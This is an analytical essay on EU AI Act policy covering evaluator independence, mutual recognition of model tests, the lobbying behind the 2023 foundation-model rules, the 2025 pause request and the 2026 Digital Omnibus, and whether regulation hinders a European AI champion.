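The new body's roles may conflict, because it is supposed to test models for developers and also help the regulator that supervises them. When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with developers in the previous 12 months. If Mistral had hired the new body in the spring, the Commission would have to consider that contract before appointing the body to evaluate a Mistral model in the autumn. The Commission could avoid this conflict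 by using separate teams or by paying for the tests itself.

Developers might also avoid an evaluator so close to the AI Office. They would gain little, because the Code already requires them to give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators.

### What Common Criteria shows about mutual recognition

Governments have solved a similar problem for security products. Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. About 30 countries, including the United States, France and Germany, recognise each other's certificates. A company can have its firewall tested in France and sell it to an American agency without repeating the whole evaluation.

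The arrangement depends on countries using the same written method and on national authorities licensing the laboratories and reviewing their work. It also depends on the authorities inspecting each other periodically, so that they don't have to rely on reputation alone. Countries can take part without issuing certificates of their own, as Britain has done since 2019.

Since 2014, members have generally had to recognise results from only the two lowest of the seven levels of testing. They accept results up to the fourth level if the evaluation follows requirements that members wrote together for that type of product. A smaller group of European countries recognises higher levels for a few products, such as smart cards. Any government can refuse a certificate for a system that handles classified information.

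AI testing has only part of what this would require. The Network's guidance begins to set out a common method for routine tests, but the Network has no licensed laboratories or inspections. Models also change faster than firewalls. A certificate applies to a particular version of a product, but a developer may change a model's filters every week without changing its name. An institute would therefore have to record exactly which weights and safeguards it tested, and repeat part of the test after any significant change.

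The EU, Britain and the United States could still save work by accepting each other's results on automated tests of knowledge and coding, with occasional checks. Each government would still run its own classified tests and its own attempts to break models' safeguards, and its experts would have more time for these harder tests. They wouldn't have to accept each other's decisions based on the shared results, so the EU's AI Office could use an American score and still restrict the model.

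The EU can move in this direction without a treaty. If UK AISI gives Anthropic a report on a new model, the Code requires Anthropic to pass it to the AI Office, so British results can already support European supervision. The same applies to CAISI's reports, except where secrecy rules prevent the developer from sharing them. The Commission has also promised criteria for who counts as a qualified external evaluator under the Code. UK AISI and CAISI could meet criteria based on competence and independence, but if evaluators must be in the EU, European officials will have to repeat much of the British and American work.

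## Has the search for a European champion weakened the rules?

The wish to protect Mistral and its German rival Aleph Alpha probably left the AI Act with weaker rules for foundation models than the European Parliament wanted in 2023. It seems to have had much less influence on the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed other parts of the Act. That law gave makers of hiring software and medical devices more time to comply, but it gave Mistral no extra time for its duties as a model developer.

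Public documents can't establish motive. Governments publish the reasons they are willing to defend, and a company that wants lighter rules for commercial reasons can ask for them by citing sovereignty.

### The 2023 talks on foundation models

In June 2023 the Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models to the draft Act, and then had to agree on a text with the member states' governments. By the autumn, the Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the governments' side, favoured stricter rules for "high-impact" models. These rules included adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

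In November, France and Germany asked the negotiators to drop this approach. They argued that it would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral, IAPP reported. The Parliament's negotiators reportedly walked out of a meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said that when he left the room, he would have given the Act at most a 10 percent chance.

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would publish a model card with details such as the number of parameters, intended uses, known limits and results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check how developers applied the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. Nobody would face penalties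 at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period, the EU could design sanctions after an impact assessment. The three governments also opposed a separate tier for the most capable models.

The plan would have given outsiders more information, but it had no clear rule against releasing a dangerous model with an accurate card.

The governments named no company in the paper. They wrote that the EU needed rules under which "European players can emerge and carry our voice and values". The fullest account of the companies' part in this comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Mistral had 22 employees and was a few months old, but its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs. As a minister in 2022, O had called for more regulation of AI, even if that meant different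 rules from America's. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger competitiveness and "technological sovereignty".

Aleph Alpha met with German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, the company argued that the EU should regulate only the uses of AI models, not the models themselves. The German government later took the same position.

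That is good evidence that Aleph Alpha had access to German officials and that they agreed with it, but the argument for regulating uses rather than models also had other sources. CCIA Europe, whose members include American technology companies, led 15 associations in asking for rules on high-risk uses and "not on the underlying technology as such". The Commission's original 2021 draft also regulated uses rather than models, so a German official could have held this view without any contact with Aleph Alpha.

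Corporate Europe Observatory has changed its emphasis. In *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), it attributed the three governments' turnaround to intense lobbying by Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Three months later it wrote that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales". Between the two publications, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment, which led Green members of the Parliament to ask whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The timing is awkward for Mistral, which had just argued for sovereign European AI, but it doesn't prove that the deal was already planned during the talks.

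According to Fortune (2023), France and Germany were more likely to be helping their own companies than American ones. This is the most plausible reading for those two countries, given what they told the other negotiators. It explains Italy's position less well, because Italy had no similarly prominent developer to protect. General worries about competitiveness probably mattered more there. The joint paper does not mention trade or pressure from Washington.

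### What the final Act kept

In December 2023 the negotiators reached a deal that gave the three governments less than they had asked for:

| | The three governments' proposal | The final Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for all models | Model cards under a code of conduct | Legal duties on documentation and copyright, lighter for open-source models |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | None | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
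| Outside checks | A body could check the use of model cards | No routine audits, but the AI Office can evaluate models |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines, starting a year after the duties |

The governments did not get their main demand, since the Act has binding rules and a stricter tier. The year without fines looks a little like the observation period in their paper, but that doesn't show they obtained it. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) attributes the exceptions for open-source models largely to pressure from the governments. These exceptions help Mistral, but they also help Alibaba and don't apply to models with systemic risk.

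The Parliament also lost most of the obligations it had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights, in the negotiations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The group points out that only GPT-4 was above the computing threshold for the stricter tier in early 2024. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said it was fine after a lot of work "on the finish line".

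The threshold protected small developers only for a while. Mistral Large 4 is probably close to it, so the rules that Mistral could accept in 2024 may now require it to do the full safety work. The threshold is a sensible way to treat a growing company because it adds duties as the company's models become more capable, whereas self-regulation would have had no such trigger.

The final rules are weaker than the Parliament's text but much stricter than the Commission's first draft, so whether the search for a champion weakened the law depends on which text they are compared with.

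### The request to stop the clock

On 3 July 2025 the heads of nearly 50 European companies wrote to the Commission asking it to pause the Act for two years. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which organised the letter, now lists 58 names on its website, including Mensch and the heads of Airbus, ASML and BNP Paribas. The signatories wanted the pause to cover both the rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due within a month.

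The executives argued that complicated rules endangered the development of "European champions" and made it harder for every industry to use AI, and that the guidelines and standards companies needed weren't ready. They seem to have cared about making AI easier to use at least as much as about the fate of Mistral, since the list of names includes the supermarket chain Carrefour, the airline Lufthansa, the sugar producer Südzucker and the puzzle maker Ravensburger, none of which is trying to build a rival to GPT. The campaign was also not purely European, since the American investment firm General Catalyst leads the initiative.

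The debate began before the letter. The Commission had said in June that it was open to a pause if the compliance tools were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). In their *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), the digital rights group EDRi and its co-signatories were already worried about what governments had discussed at two Council meetings that month.

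ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reports that the Commission refused the pause and insisted on the legal deadlines. But the Commission left open the possibility of a later delay. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that it refused a general grace period "at this stage". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Virkkunen told Politico that a decision on the high-risk rules would depend partly on whether the standards were finished.

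The Commission published the Code of Practice, the detailed version of the rules, on 10 July. Mistral agreed to sign it almost at once, within about eight days of asking for a two-year pause. OpenAI made the same promise on 11 July, becoming the second leading company to do so after Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

The two decisions are compatible, because a company can lobby against a rule and still prepare to follow it. One complaint in the letter was that the Code hadn't appeared, but it appeared a week later. After the Commission refused to move the August deadline, signing was also the simplest way for Mistral to show that it complied. Mistral's signature shows that it did not consider the Code too burdensome for a European developer, which weakens the claim that the rules for models made a champion impossible.

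### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, four and a half months after refusing the pause. The Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the law entered into force on 27 July, according to Fazlioglu, a researcher at the IAPP. The deal came five weeks before the American order against Anthropic's models, so the order can't have caused it.

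| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and power grids | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
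| Ban on AI for making sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

For some products, the postponement will last much longer than 16 months. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline can keep selling the same design after it without meeting the new requirements. A supplier that started selling a safety system to private power companies in November 2027 could still be selling it years later, and would have to comply only once it significantly changed the design. This rewards companies for leaving old systems unchanged, even when those systems need improving.

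The law also narrows the definition of a "safety component". The recitals exclude AI that only makes a service more efficient or convenient. But a component still counts if its failure would endanger people or property, so a grid operator can't avoid the rules by describing a dangerous system as an efficiency tool. AI in machinery moves to a separate machinery law, which the Commission must bring up to a similar level of protection by August 2028.

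In other respects the Omnibus strengthens supervision. The AI Office becomes the main supervisor of AI systems developed by the same corporate group as their underlying model, with some exceptions. It also gains authority over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The law falls short of the general retreat some companies hoped for, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause.

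### Which explanation fits the Omnibus?

The official explanation for the delay is that standards and national authorities weren't ready, and the record supports this. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems. Small companies had complained about the same problem in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*.

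The different treatment of general-purpose models also fits. The EU kept the rules for these models, whose developers can follow the Code even though the Commission hasn't requested harmonised standards. Companies had no such practical guide to the rules it postponed.

Mistral had asked for a delay to the duties on models, but the Omnibus left those duties in place. A government that mainly wanted to protect Mistral would have granted the delay, so this is the best evidence that the search for an AI champion didn't drive the law. The law may still have been meant to protect European industry more broadly, since European makers of machinery and medical devices gained a good deal. It also extends some of the relief for small businesses to companies that have outgrown that category, because the EU wants them to keep growing.

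Late standards made a delay convenient, but the EU had an alternative. The Act lets the Commission write its own technical specifications if the standards bodies fail, and it could have tried to finish those before delaying. A general concern about competitiveness explains the permanent changes, such as the narrower definition of a safety component, better than the missing standards do. In his 2024 report on the EU economy, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed inconsistent and restrictive regulation for part of Europe's weakness, and European officials have repeated his argument since.

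The evidence for American pressure is thin. Csernatoni recounts that US Vice President JD Vance told Europeans in Paris in February 2025 to ease their technology rules. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says American lobbying for deregulation had some influence on the EU's priorities, but only in a single sentence. If Washington had shaped the Omnibus directly, the law would probably have given relief to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which develop most of the leading models. But it gave them no relief from the rules on models and increased supervision of their systems. American pressure may still have made European officials more willing to simplify their rules. The recitals couldn't show whether it did, because no government would write in them that it had given in to Washington.

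The European Commission originally wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead. That is an improvement, because experts from the affected companies help write the standards and could otherwise have delayed the law by working slowly. Mistral AI still recommends such a link for new EU rules in general.

### Dependence as a reason to enforce the Act

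The lack of a European frontier developer can also make enforcement more attractive, because without one the EU relies on its roughly 450 million customers and its powers under the Act for leverage. After the American restrictions of June 2026, the Commission didn't propose loosening the Act to help Europe catch up. In July, Virkkunen presented an action plan that included no new legislation and focused on enforcing existing rules, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

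The burden of strict rules has shifted since 2023, when ministers thought that tough duties would hurt two European companies whose founders they knew. Enforcement against OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't directly burden any European developer, and it might help Mistral sell more. If Europe gets a real champion, the AI Office may come under pressure to treat it leniently, just when the company's models become capable enough to need close supervision.

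Dependence on foreign models also makes the AI Office's threat to withdraw them less credible. If it withdrew a model that European banks used to find security flaws, the banks would suffer along with the developer. An adequate European replacement would make it easier for officials to act against foreign companies, but it could also weaken enforcement against its own developer.

### Brake, substitute or selling point?

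The heads of Mistral, SAP, Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Nokia and Siemens are among those who see regulation as an obstacle to autonomy. In a joint article quoted by The Stack, they complained that "Europe is still debating regulation" while others were expanding AI in robots and other physical systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus failed to fix this. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only bought time.

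The AI Act can't explain most of Europe's lag, although complying with rules costs money and a small developer has fewer lawyers than Google. Figures from Draghi's report, quoted by Csernatoni, show that 73 percent of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States, and the Act's duties for models began only in August 2025. In 2023 AI companies in the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital, against $68 billion in the United States. Csernatoni blames scarce capital, divided markets and dependence on foreign cloud companies more than regulation. Mistral's own proposals support this view, since most of them concern visas, investment and public contracts. Csernatoni concedes that a reputation for strict rules can deter investors even if it is undeserved.

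Others treat regulation as a substitute for having leading companies. The EU used the size of its market to spread its privacy rules abroad, and could try to do the same for AI. *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024) doubts that AI rules will carry as much weight while Europe contributes so little to the research. That seems too pessimistic about safety, because a developer that wants European customers has to follow the Act wherever it did its research, and the EU can stop it from selling an unsafe model there. The paper is right about autonomy, though, because the EU can't make the US government let a company sell a good model in Europe.

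The third position is that strict rules can help European models sell. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) compares AI with medicines and aviation, where strong regulation often accompanied major advances. People board aircraft partly because they trust the inspections. In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the Centre for Future Generations warns Europe's open-weight developers that one serious case of misuse could turn the public and governments against open models altogether, much as nuclear accidents turned them against nuclear power. The think tank therefore wants developers to provide stronger evidence of safety before they publish more capable models.

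Compliance with the AI Act is a weak selling point for a European company, however, because American and Chinese companies that sell models in the EU have to comply too. To stand out on safety, a European developer would have to publish better test results than its rivals, and Mistral appears to publish less than the leading American companies.

Public buyers could make that effort worthwhile. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that when two models are equally capable, governments should prefer one with demonstrated safety evaluations over one without published assessments. Mistral wants a preference for European suppliers in strategic sectors, but its three criteria are where a company has its seat, who controls it and where it does its work, so a developer could meet them without testing its model.
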